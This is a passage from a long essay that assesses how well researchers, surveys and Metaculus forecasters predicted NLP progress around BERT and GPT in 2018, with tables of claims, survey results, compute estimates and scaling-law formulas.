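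| Speaker | Date (2018) | Claim | How checkable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June | Much to gain from more computation and data | Fairly: names the means, but no amount or date | Right |
| OpenAI | June | Substantial gains likely from more elaborate fine-tuning | Fairly, for the same reason | Little support: BERT gained mainly from its pretraining and size |
| Ruder | July | Pretrained language models replace word vectors within a year | Well: a date and an event, though no share of users | Right about the switch, probably early for the field as a whole |
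| Ruder | July | Most common sense requires information from outside text | Poorly: no test or date | Too pessimistic, judging by GPT-3 |
| Ruder | July | One model can't serve every task | Poorly: names only one kind of task | Mostly wrong |
| Isabelle Augenstein | By September | Many innovative papers on transfer within a few years | Fairly, apart from "innovative" | Right about the number |
| Jeff Dean | November | More computing power will improve language systems | Fairly: names the means | Right |
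| Sam Bowman | November | Useful summaries of messy information are far away | Poorly: no date | Can't be graded |
| Gary Marcus | November | Fast progress may not last | Fairly: scores measure speed, but he set no threshold | Wrong on the main benchmarks |
| Gary Marcus | November | Systems are far from understanding prose | Describes 2018 | Supported for 2018 by later experiments |
| Oren Etzioni | November | Progress is explosive | Describes 2018 | Supported by the benchmark scores |
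| Oren Etzioni | November | Machines are far from human common sense | Describes 2018 | Supported for 2018 |
| Ruder | December | More pretraining exercises tailored to particular tasks | Fairly | Not where the next big gains came from |

The optimists predicted what would happen next more accurately, while the doubters were mostly right about what existing systems lacked. But the optimists also made safer predictions. Almost any later progress would have confirmed the claim of "significant room for improvement." Marcus's doubt about speed was easier to refute, so it is a little harsh to count him as simply wrong and OpenAI as simply right. OpenAI and Dean also said where the improvement would come from, which makes their statements valuable because readers could have checked that claim as larger models appeared.

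Dean and the OpenAI team could also help make their own forecasts come true, because their organisations would build the larger models. That is a reason to give them less credit for insight, but it also made their forecasts more useful to outsiders. When someone who oversees Google's AI work calls the current model small, it suggests that the next one will be larger.

Marcus also argued that if researchers only work on tasks that suit their methods, scores will rise quickly without much progress on harder problems. SuperGLUE is a reasonable test of this because its designers looked for tasks that were hard for BERT, and models still passed the human baseline within two years. But all its tasks are short exercises with answers that a program can score. The result therefore counts against Marcus's prediction about speed, but his point about task selection partly holds.

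Common sense took longer than the SWAG result suggested. According to an excerpt from a later MIT Technology Review article, another paper from Etzioni's institute used puzzles like the pronoun questions in GLUE to argue that machines still didn't understand what they read or wrote. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Yejin Choi, who studies common sense in AI, rated GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, near zero at producing common-sense knowledge. She called GPT-3 "about two-thirds good", though still noisy. These are one researcher's informal estimates, but they support Etzioni's 2018 view. They also count against Ruder's stronger claim that systems would need sources other than text, because GPT-3 had learned from text.

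The doubt about a single model proved less accurate. Nazneen Rajani, who later founded an AI company, told Quanta Magazine that a user could teach GPT-3 a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Ruder's narrower point, that word prediction is only a proxy for understanding language, holds up better, since companies put their models through further training before releasing them as assistants.

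Evidence against Ruder's December expectation about specialised exercises appeared within a year. In 2019, the RoBERTa team retrained BERT's design and took first place on GLUE. The team dropped the sentence-order exercise that Ruder had admired because, according to Quanta Magazine, it had made performance worse. The gains came from more text, longer passages, longer training and a harder version of the word-prediction exercise.

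### How quickly people switched

Ruder's one-year prediction is the only 2018 statement in the table with a deadline, so it should be tested against the best available evidence. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) counted citations in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers there cited BERT. Only two other works had ever passed 20% in a single year: the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (27% in 2021) and GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors (21% in 2019).

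GloVe was therefore still a standard reference in the year when Ruder expected word vectors to give way. This doesn't refute him, because papers often cite a method for comparison or as history, and much of the work published in 2019 had begun before BERT came out. Gururaja and colleagues point out that some papers also cite BERT without using it, so its 46.7% calls for the same caution.

In October 2019, Quanta Magazine reported that nearly every system on the GLUE leaderboard used BERT or a variation on it. A year earlier, Dirk Hovy, one of the experts whom Kamper and colleagues had consulted, wrote that it was hard to find a paper without word vectors, often still those from word2vec. This suggests that Ruder was right about the most competitive researchers and a year or so early about everyone else, though no count of what practitioners in companies downloaded in July 2019 settles whether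 that is so.

Several people remember the switch as abrupt. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Quanta Magazine that many projects "were dropped on the floor" when BERT came out. Anna Rogers recalled that her research group decided to work on BERT because it was the trend. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had worked in computer vision and who compared the period to the years after the 2012 ImageNet result, when every other paper seemed to fine-tune an ImageNet network on some new dataset. This recollection supports Ruder's ImageNet comparison, which was also about reusing networks.

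Software made the switch easier. Interviewees said that after BERT came out and the software company Hugging Face grew, researchers went from sharing programming tools to sharing pretrained models. Some said new students could now get started in a few weeks instead of six months. Ruder had expected pretraining to spread because the models were good and people could download them, and he seems to have been right about both.

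### Memory and the record of 2018

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how likely they had thought it was. Suppose that in July 2018 someone gave machines a 10% chance of passing the human baseline on GLUE within a year. After it happened, the same person might sincerely remember having said 40%. Detecting the error requires a dated statement from before the event. Asking people how confident they are in the memory doesn't help, because the memory itself has changed.

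A memory of having been surprised is less suspect in this respect, since the bias pushes the other way. But people may still say "nobody saw it coming" because it makes a better story and excuses them for having missed it. A reader should check a claim to have foreseen the outcome by looking for a statement made at the time, and a claim that nobody foresaw it by looking for someone who did.

Bowman's best-known recollection is from October 2019, when he told Quanta Magazine that BERT's arrival a year earlier was "definitely the 'oh, crap' moment", though the magazine cleaned up his language. He said the field had reacted with incredulity because BERT's scores on many tasks were close to what researchers had thought would be the limit. After GPT took first place in June 2018, according to the article, he still assumed that systems were a long way from approaching human performance.

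The record from 2018 mostly supports Bowman's account. The GLUE paper, which he co-wrote that April, described the benchmark as beyond current methods, and Ruder wrote in December that models had solved SWAG unexpectedly quickly. Bowman's comment to the New York Times was calmer, but it concerned distant goals for the technology and doesn't conflict with surprise at a benchmark score. The claim that the whole field was incredulous is harder to confirm. Dean and Devlin, at least, sounded as if BERT was roughly what they had been working towards.

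By the time that article appeared, reporters were more interested in what BERT couldn't do. The article's author told newsletter subscribers in Curious For Living's *Y Kant AI Read?* (2019), "BERT can't read. Not really." Much of the article was about spurious cues, and Quanta Magazine later observed that the article had never used the phrase "large language model".

In 2025 the magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers about the years since 2017. Several remembered dismissing the transformer when it first appeared. R. Thomas McCoy's research team discussed that summer whether to look into transformers and concluded that they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts of Stanford said the paper had passed him by. Ray Mooney, at the University of Texas, remembered thinking it was interesting but conceptually wrong for language. Rajani, who was his student and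 attended the same reading group, also remembered his lack of enthusiasm, but she recalled that she and others had seen a possible turning point. Her memory of her own foresight may well be accurate, but hindsight bias can produce such memories.

Augenstein's answer from 2018 supports the general picture. She listed long texts as an open problem and explained that most models at the time were recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, which handle long contexts badly. She called another kind of recurrent network a potentially promising direction, although the transformer was already a year old.

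Bowman's recollection of what people believed after BERT matters more for forecasting. He told Quanta Magazine that "the background assumption" was that transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. If his account is accurate, researchers learned in 2018 that the limit they had assumed was wrong, then assumed another one slightly higher.

The statements from 2018 don't show this belief as clearly as Bowman remembers it. OpenAI had written of significant room for improvement with the existing approach, Dean was planning to go well beyond BERT, and Ruder saw untapped potential. The belief fits the experts at the Indaba better. Many of them wanted common sense or linguistic structure built into the models, although they were writing before BERT. Bowman may be describing academic researchers in particular. He says in the same interviews that the people working on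 scaling in industry had never engaged closely with academic NLP, and that the two groups came to different views because they rarely talked.

He also recalls becoming increasingly convinced, as he checked submissions to his benchmark, that scaling was the main driver of progress. The evidence for this is partial. The SuperGLUE paper, which he co-wrote in 2019, named scaling as only one of several reasons for the progress on GLUE, and in the 2019 interview he spoke mainly about the need for harder tests. He gives no date for the change, so his view may have formed gradually over the next year or two.

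Some recollections understate what people knew in 2018. Tal Linzen, a linguist at New York University and Google, said that he would never have expected people to get results just by typing an instruction into a language model, and that he didn't think anyone would have. He is surely right about himself, but the tests that OpenAI published in June 2018 used a primitive version of the idea. Adding "very" to a review and reading the model's next word gets an answer without training the model for the task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, presents systems that learn tasks from examples occurring naturally in text as a promising path. According to the full New York Times article, outside researchers had also used OpenAI's technology to build the leading entry in a chatbot competition. The idea was public in 2018, but it worked so badly that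 most people had no reason to expect it to succeed.

When his group got early access to GPT-3 in 2020, Potts expected to show with some logic questions that it had only memorised impressive answers. After several attempts, he had to admit to the group that it was "much more than a party trick". Like McCoy's story, this one doesn't flatter the person telling it, which is some reason to believe it. Callison-Burch said he hadn't predicted ChatGPT, and that only his earlier shock over GPT-3 had prepared him for it.

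Rogers, by contrast, doesn't regard the change as a shift in principle. Since the days of word vectors, she said, the premise had been to learn from a large amount of text in the hope that it would help with something else. The early work of Collobert and Weston, and of Dai and Le, supports her. People failed to foresee how well this familiar idea would work.

Gururaja and colleagues collected memories more systematically, interviewing 26 researchers for about an hour each. They took notes and sorted the answers into themes, which they revised along the way. The participants described a recurring cycle in which many people apply an important paper's method to one task after another until the easy results run out, and then attention turns to the method's flaws. BERT fits this pattern well, since the studies of spurious cues followed a rush of record scores.

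The interviews also help explain why the speed of progress in 2018 was a surprise. One participant recalled that researchers had spent about 20 years improving at part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on). Participants said that systems now solved most new benchmarks within a few years, or even months. Someone judging by the older benchmarks would have expected GLUE and SWAG to take much longer to solve than they did.

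The study's timing, though, makes it weaker evidence of what people thought in 2018. The interviews ran from November 2022 to May 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and participants often brought those systems up. Participants also needed at least three publications in the field, so people who left NLP early or never got established are missing. Most participants worked at North American institutions. The researchers checked that the changes people described had happened by using citation counts, which can confirm that BERT spread quickly but not what anyone expected.

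Jeremy Howard later made the clearest claim of foresight. In an online discussion in 2025, a participant wrote that nobody in the field had expected modern language models. Howard replied that he had created ULMFiT because he thought pretraining a language model on general text and then fine-tuning it was the right way to build broadly capable systems. He wrote that the idea "has largely developed as I planned", though almost nobody had agreed with him at the time. The other participant then conceded that a tiny minority had expected it. A third participant recalled that Phil Blunsom, who taught at Oxford and worked at DeepMind, used to argue that predicting the next word could lead to general AI.

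Part of Howard's claim has good support from the time. ULMFiT appeared in January 2018, and its method of pretraining on general text and then fine-tuning is the one that spread. That June, OpenAI presented GPT as partly an extension of ULMFiT. But the experiments in the ULMFiT paper are all on sorting texts into categories. Howard's comments to the New York Times that November show that he expected uses in law and medicine and bots that could pass for people, which went further than most of the other predictions quoted in the article. He didn't mention a general assistant that follows written instructions in those comments, so the part of his claim that covers today's chatbots rests on his memory.

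## Surveys and forecasting platforms from 2016 to 2020

In the years around the pretraining shift, two large surveys asked machine learning researchers for forecasts with numbers and dates, and volunteers made others on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The forecasts cover translation, question answering, essay writing and a few language benchmarks. Because they were recorded at the time, they show how surprising the progress was more reliably than people's memories do, although few of them concern what changed in 2018.

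### What researchers predicted in 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report a survey they ran between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They wrote to all 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main meetings in machine learning, and 352 (21%) responded. A journal published the paper a year later as *Viewpoint* (2018), with the same headline dates. The answers date from two years before BERT, though the journal's date might suggest they come from the same year.

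The survey covered 32 milestones. Each went to a random group of respondents, who estimated when it would be feasible. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of feasibility reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

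To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's three numbers, giving the probability that the milestone would be feasible within $t$ years. They then averaged the curves of all $m$ people,

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} F_i(t),$$

and reported the time at which the average reached 50%. They call this the median, but it isn't the middle person's answer. These are the results for the main language milestones.

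| Milestone | Standard | People | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Better than an expert who has internet access | 46 | 7.2 | 2023 |
| Translation | About as good as a fluent bilingual without training as a translator | 42 | 8.0 | 2024 |
| Telephone banking | As good as human operators, without annoying customers more | 31 | 8.2 | 2024 |
| School essay | High grades in a high-school history class, and no plagiarism detected | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 |
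| Open-ended factual questions | Better than an expert | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 |
| Questions without a definite answer | Good answers in ordinary language | 47 | 10.0 | 2026 |
| Bestselling fiction | Good enough for the New York Times list | 27 | 33.0 | 2049 |

One short factual question is which poisonous substance oleander contains, and one open-ended question is what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave.

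None of the milestones mentions pretraining or a benchmark score, so the survey isn't direct evidence of whether anyone expected the events of 2018. The researchers surveyed also weren't chosen for their knowledge of NLP. NIPS and ICML cover machine learning in general, and many NLP specialists publish mainly at their own conferences. Those who answered had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who didn't. Grace and colleagues describe the differences between the two groups as small.

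The dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the 2016 answers by question format. Among the 20 people asked when there would be an even chance of AI writing the school essay, the median answer was seven years. Among the 22 asked for probabilities, the median answers were 25% within ten years and 50% within 20. The even-chance date was therefore around 2023 for the first group and 2036 for the second. The published figure of 9.6 years combines both sets of answers and may not represent the view of either group.

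### How the predictions turned out

Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems had publicly achieved two of the milestones by the start of 2022, both in games. In July 2019 a program called Pluribus beat top poker players, about two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents gave this an even chance of happening. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human standard on a full set of Atari video games. The forecasts implied about four achievements by the start of 2022, though anything from one to seven would have been consistent with them. The lack of language milestones in the count is weak evidence of slow progress, because Zhang and colleagues thought that the essay and the short factual questions might already be feasible and knew of nobody who had run the tests.

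In an informal scoring of all 32 milestones in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, labs were judged to have met ten. The forecasts had implied about nine. The ten included all three kinds of question answering, writing simple Python programs and explaining a game-playing program's moves. Labs had met only one of the seven milestones that involved playing games to a high standard or learning them quickly, and none of the three that required a robot (folding laundry, assembling Lego and running a five-kilometre race). By this count, language and coding had moved faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics had moved more slowly. The two harder kinds of question answering came about three years before their dates in the table.

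The scoring also measured the forecasts' overall accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ that forecasters gave an event and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Multiplying the time until each of their predicted dates by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26, and dividing it by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. So the experts had no obvious overall tendency to expect progress too early or too late.

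With only 32 milestones, though, a couple of disputed judgements can change that verdict. The scoring counted the school essay as unmet because the essays teachers had publicly graded had done badly. Critics found this odd, since writing essays was one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and better examples from Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon appeared. The experts' forecast for the essay was treated as 10%, so changing the outcome from "no" to "yes" raises that item's squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over the 32 milestones, this increase adds 0.025 to the overall score.

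The scoring also counted the Atari milestone as unmet, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted it as met. Also changing that would add 0.025 to the experts' score, making it slightly worse than the score of someone who answered 50% to everything. In fairness to the experts, the scoring rounded their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. For example, someone who gives the essay milestone an even chance within seven years presumably gives it well over 10% within five and a half.

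Other judgements were just as debatable. The judgement on translation relied partly on a few bilingual people who thought they could still translate better than the machine. Critics argued that the Python milestone required a system to work out a sorting program from examples, but that a model trained on large amounts of public code had already seen the answer.

The evidence that games progressed slowly is weaker than the evidence that language progressed fast. The original question was about what a lab could do, but the scoring relied on what labs had publicly done. Respondents expected machines to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by about 2020, and nobody had managed it, but Zhang and colleagues note that no large organisation seemed to have tried. The language milestones that labs had met don't have this problem, because a public success shows that something is feasible.

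Even so, these successes came at the end of a period that included BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They suggest that experts in 2016 underestimated progress in language over the next six or seven years, but they don't show how much of the surprise came in 2018.

### The 2019 survey, after BERT and GPT-2

A second survey comes closer to isolating the effect of 2018 on forecasts. Zhang and colleagues collected most of its answers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, about a year after BERT and seven months after GPT-2. They contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences, and received 524 responses, 296 of them usable for the forecasts. They also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016.

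The milestones were harder to reach in the 2019 survey than in the 2016 one. Respondents in 2019 estimated when each milestone would be achieved and made public, instead of when it would be feasible, and the school essay became a ten-page college essay. A forecast that moved earlier is therefore good evidence that opinions had changed, but one that moved later may only reflect the new wording.

The table compares the median answers for three milestones. Each median is based on answers from 12 to 26 people, and the two surveys had different respondents.

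| Milestone | Question format | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Years until an even chance | 7 | 5 |
| Translation | Chance within ten years | 50% | 80% |
| Essay | Years until an even chance | 7 | 10 |
| Essay | Chance within ten years | 25% | 85% |
| Bestselling fiction | Years until an even chance | 30 | 15 |
| Bestselling fiction | Chance within ten years | 1% | 20% |

The expected date for translation hardly moved, from 2023 (seven years after the middle of 2016) to 2024 (five years after the autumn of 2019). For the essay, forecasts in the two formats moved in opposite directions. People who named a year put the harder essay at 2029, six years later than their counterparts in 2016 had put the easier one, while those who gave probabilities had become much more confident.

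The choice of years may explain part of this. Respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 and for one, five and ten years in 2019, so ten years went from the shortest period to the longest. If people spread their probabilities over whatever range they see, they will give ten years a higher chance when it is the longest period.

Bestselling fiction is the clearest case of a change, because both formats show one, although the samples were too small for it to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues report that the combined date moved from 2059 to 2034, and suggest that language models such as BERT may be the reason. But the 2059 date comes from their own method of combining the 2016 answers, and Grace and colleagues got 2049 from the same survey. The middle answers in the table imply a move from about 2046 to 2034, which is 12 years rather than 25.

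Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 were expected sooner in the 2019 survey, despite its stricter wording. Researchers had probably become more optimistic about at least some near-term abilities. But large shifts also occurred in mathematics, where the expected date for matching the best entrants in an undergraduate competition moved 29 years closer. Progress in language may have contributed to a more general optimism, or the two may have been largely unrelated.

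### The same people, three years later

The researchers who took part in both surveys should be more informative, because a change in their answers can't come from sampling different people. Of the 352 respondents from 2016, 84 replied to the later survey, and Zhang and colleagues could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. They mainly compared forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

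The group's combined date for an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076 over three years that included BERT and GPT-2. The change wasn't statistically significant, and the results again depended on the format of the question. Among the 27 people who gave a number of years, the median fell from 47 in 2016 to 40 in 2019, which moved the date slightly closer, from 2063 to 2059. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

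If the change was really close to zero, these researchers may have expected roughly as much progress as 2018 brought, but some may not have noticed it. Others may have been impressed by BERT but thought it mattered little for machines that can do *every* task, including physical work. Disappointment about robots or driverless cars could also have cancelled out a pleasant surprise about language.

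Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the date people forecast for high-level machine intelligence is a poor measure of their surprise about language. Among new respondents in 2019, they found no correlation between the dates people gave for human-level machine intelligence, which had a slightly less demanding definition, and the dates they gave for the milestones. People seem to have treated the long-term question almost separately from the near-term ones.

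The panel's language forecasts would be a better test, but very few people answered those questions twice. Nine named a year for translation in both surveys, and their median forecast moved from five years away (2021) to ten years away (2029). The stricter wording may account for some of this change. Only four people got the essay question in the same format both times, which is too few to support a conclusion. There is therefore too little data to tell whether BERT and GPT-2 changed the minds of people who had already made a forecast.

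### Language questions on Metaculus

On Metaculus, anyone with an account can answer a question and revise the answer until the question closes. The site combines these answers into a community forecast. The final community forecast therefore reflects what people knew shortly before the question closed, which can be years after it opened.

| Question | Open for forecasts | Final community forecast | Outcome |
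|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at the 2018 Winograd contest | Dec 2016 – Feb 2018 | 33% | Ambiguous |
| Translation matches professionals on "word accuracy" | Aug 2017 – Aug 2018 | 26 Jan 2021 | 2 Oct 2018 |
| Best score at the 2019/2020 Winograd contest | June 2018 – May 2020 | 88.7 | Ambiguous |
| A score of 90 on SuperGLUE by May 2020 | Aug – Dec 2019 | 85% | No |
| Human baseline on SuperGLUE | Aug – Nov 2020 | 11 March 2021 | 30 Dec 2020 |
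| Best SuperGLUE score in June 2021 | Dec 2020 – Feb 2021 | 90.5 | 90.4 |

The translation question is the only one in the table that closed shortly before BERT and had a clear outcome. In Metaculus' *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017), 160 people forecast when machines would match professional translators on that measure. When the question closed, less than a month after Ruder's essay in The Gradient, the median forecast was January 2021, with a quarter of the probability on dates before late August 2019. The official answer was 2 October 2018, more than two years before the median, although forecasters hadn't ruled out a date that early.

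This fits the view that progress in language was surprising in 2018, but it is weak evidence about pretraining. Translation systems of the time learned mainly from sentences paired with their translations, so they could improve without the methods of ULMFiT or BERT. Claims of human-level translation were also controversial, and Bowman later used one from 2018 as an example of overclaiming.

The two Winograd questions are about a contest in which programs solve pronoun puzzles like those in GLUE's WNLI task. In 2016 no program in the contest did much better than chance. On Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), 72 forecasters gave a 33% chance of significant progress at the next contest. The question closed in February 2018, a month after ULMFiT appeared. The organisers cancelled the contest, so nobody can say whether 33% was too low.

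Anthony (2018) opened the follow-up question, *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, on 16 June 2018, five days after OpenAI announced GPT. The final community forecast was 88.7, but the question stayed open until 1 May 2020, and by then researchers had published scores of around 90% on the original set of puzzles. The 77 forecasters could have been relying on the latest papers, so the final figure is no evidence of what people expected in June 2018. Even at the close they weren't very certain, since half of the final forecast's probability lay between about 82 and 93, according to Metaculus. The outcome was ambiguous, as it had been for the earlier contest.

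The SuperGLUE questions are easier to interpret. Barnett (2020), in *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline on SuperGLUE?*, opened one on 6 August 2020. The final forecast by 37 people was 11 March 2021, only ten weeks after the official answer of 30 December 2020. Their task was easy, though, because Google's T5 had already come within a point of the human baseline and several large companies were competing for the top place. Forecasters only had to foresee that somebody would soon find one more small improvement, rather than a new method.

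The question on the best score in June 2021 was easier still. In Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), 71 people forecast 90.5, and the result was 90.4. The leaderboard already showed 90.3 when final answers were due. Scores near the top of a benchmark have little room to move, so predicting little change is usually very accurate. The same approach would have failed badly for GLUE in April 2018, when scores still had plenty of room to rise.

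Forecasters sometimes misjudged progress even when models were close to the target. In Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), 74 people gave an 85% chance to a SuperGLUE score of at least 90 by the following May. The question opened soon after RoBERTa's large gains, and T5 nearly reached 90 before the question closed, but models didn't gain the last fraction of a point until around the end of 2020. The community's Brier score on this question is $0.85^2$, or about 0.72. Forecasters had seen models improve quickly on benchmarks and apparently expected the same speed until they reached the target.

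They were also too optimistic about how well language models would predict words. The usual measure for a text of $N$ words is perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = p(t_1, \dots, t_N)^{-1/N},$$

which is lower for better models. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. In Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?*, which concerned a standard collection of English text, 33 forecasters expected 39.6. The result was 50.1, well outside the range of roughly 36 to 44 that they had given an even chance.

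These few questions can't establish a general bias. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers a larger set, including 41 questions on whether some development would happen by a given date. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, summarises that 2021 review as finding weak and inconclusive evidence, from 64 AI questions, that forecasters expected progress too soon. Even such a bias wouldn't show that they would have anticipated the advances of 2018. Many people started making numerical forecasts of AI benchmarks only after BERT had shown how fast scores could rise. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Metaculus ran a dedicated series of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety experts.

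### The missing forecast of GLUE scores

A useful forecast of the 2018 jump would have been simple to write. In June, after GPT raised the best GLUE score to 72.8, someone could have published a probability that the score would reach 80 by the end of the year. BERT reached 80.5 in October. Nobody seems to have published a dated, numerical forecast of this rise, although one could still turn up in an old bet or forum comment.

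The lack of a forecast doesn't mean people would have given low odds. GLUE was only six months old when BERT appeared, and most of the researchers who knew it well were building systems or tests, not answering forecasting questions. If asked in June, the GPT team might have given a fairly high probability, since it had just written of significant room for improvement.

The claim that the jump was unanticipated therefore rests mostly on testimony, such as Bowman's account of the field's disbelief and Ruder's remark in December that models had beaten SWAG unexpectedly quickly. Metaculus's translation question and the 2016 survey offer some indirect support, because in both cases progress in language came sooner than the median forecast. Neither gives the odds well-informed people would have given to a gain of eight GLUE points in four months, so nobody can calculate how large the surprise was.

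## Whether trends in computation and data could have predicted the jump

By June 2018, anyone forecasting GLUE scores could have looked up how fast the computation used in AI experiments was growing, how a language model's errors shrink as its training text grows, and two dated scores on the benchmark. We can compare a forecast based on this information with BERT's actual score. Experiments published with BERT and afterward help explain the difference.

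### GPT's training in numbers

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For large experiments they often use the petaflop/s-day, which is a thousand trillion operations per second, kept up for a day:

$$1 \text{ petaflop/s-day} = 10^{15} \times 86{,}400 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}.$$

OpenAI ended its announcement of GPT with an estimate in this unit. The team had used eight graphics chips for 30 days. Each chip can perform at most 12 trillion operations per second, or 0.012 petaflops, and the team assumed that it achieved about a third of that in practice:

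$$8 \times 30 \times 0.012 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.96 \text{ petaflop/s-days}.$$

Devlin and colleagues give no such figure for BERT. They say only that training the larger version took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips. *ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a pretraining method that needs less computation, is the best basis for a comparison because it lists operation counts for all the main systems. The figures in the last column below are converted from those counts.

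| System | First appeared | Operations | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | February 2018 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.04 |
| GPT | June 2018 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.46 |
| BERT, smaller version | October 2018 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.74 |
| BERT, larger version | October 2018 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa, fully trained | July 2019 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 37 |

The table's figure for GPT is about half of OpenAI's own. OpenAI estimated from chip time and an assumed efficiency instead of counting operations, and a gap of this size is normal between the two methods. *Efficient transfer learning for NLP with ELECTRA* (2021) also used chip time, and it gives 0.95 petaflop/s-days for both GPT and the smaller BERT. Another figure in circulation for the larger BERT is 9 petaflop/s-days, four times the one in the table.

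The ratio of the larger BERT's training computation to GPT's is easier to check than either total. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT for a million steps, as many as GPT, with four times as many passages per step. But for nine-tenths of the steps the passages were only a quarter as long as GPT's, so BERT processed about 1.3 times as much text. The larger BERT also has about three times as many parameters. Computation grows roughly with parameters times text, so training the larger BERT took about four times as much computation as training GPT, close to the factor of almost five in the table.

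### The computation trend of May 2018

A month before GPT, OpenAI published *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, which estimated the computation used for well-known results from 2012 onwards. It starts with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and ends with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Over that period, the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every three and a half months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's comparison with Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips, which would have given only a twelvefold increase.

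GPT used far less computation than the largest experiments. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days (OpenAI's figure of 0.0058 for AlexNet, multiplied by 300,000), well over a thousand times GPT's total. Google's translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days, had used about 80 times as much as GPT. A trend line for the largest experiments therefore couldn't have predicted GPT or BERT, because both fall far below it.

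The general trend in computation showed that language pretraining had room to grow. A company had already used 80 times as much computation as GPT on one translation system, so the money and chips existed for a much bigger GPT, and language pretraining could grow faster than the general trend until it caught up, which it did. From ELMo to the larger BERT, computation rose 58-fold in eight months, while the general trend implies about fivefold. RoBERTa, nine months later, used 17 times as much as the larger BERT. By 2020, GPT-3 had reached 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than AlphaGo Zero.

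Two days after Ruder's essay, Carey (2018) wrote in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth in computation at this rate would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI thought it might last several more years, since the largest runs used hardware costing only millions of dollars and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Later researchers, with data up to 2021, found a doubling time closer to six months. The disagreement over how long the growth could last concerned the most expensive experiments, so it had little bearing on a model trained on a single eight-chip machine.

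The trend also didn't measure scores, so a forecaster still needed some rule connecting more computation, or more text, with better results. OpenAI warned that past growth wasn't enough to predict "what will happen while it continues".

### Error curves before BERT

Researchers at Baidu had published part of such a rule in December 2017. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained networks on increasingly large portions of a dataset and measured their errors on examples not used in training. For word prediction, they used between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word collection of English text and searched for the best network size at each step. The study, which included similar experiments on translation, speech and photographs, used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

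Their measure of error for language models is the loss, the average surprise at each word:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

The loss $L$ carries the same information as perplexity, the measure used in the Metaculus question on Penn Treebank, because perplexity equals $e^L$. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

The loss followed a power law. If $m$ is the amount of training text, then

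$$L(m) = a\, m^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $b$ was about 0.066 for word prediction. Under a power law, multiplying the text by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Suppose, with an invented starting point, that a model trained on a million words has a loss of 4.

| Training text (words) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.00 | 55 |
| 10 million | 3.44 | 31 |
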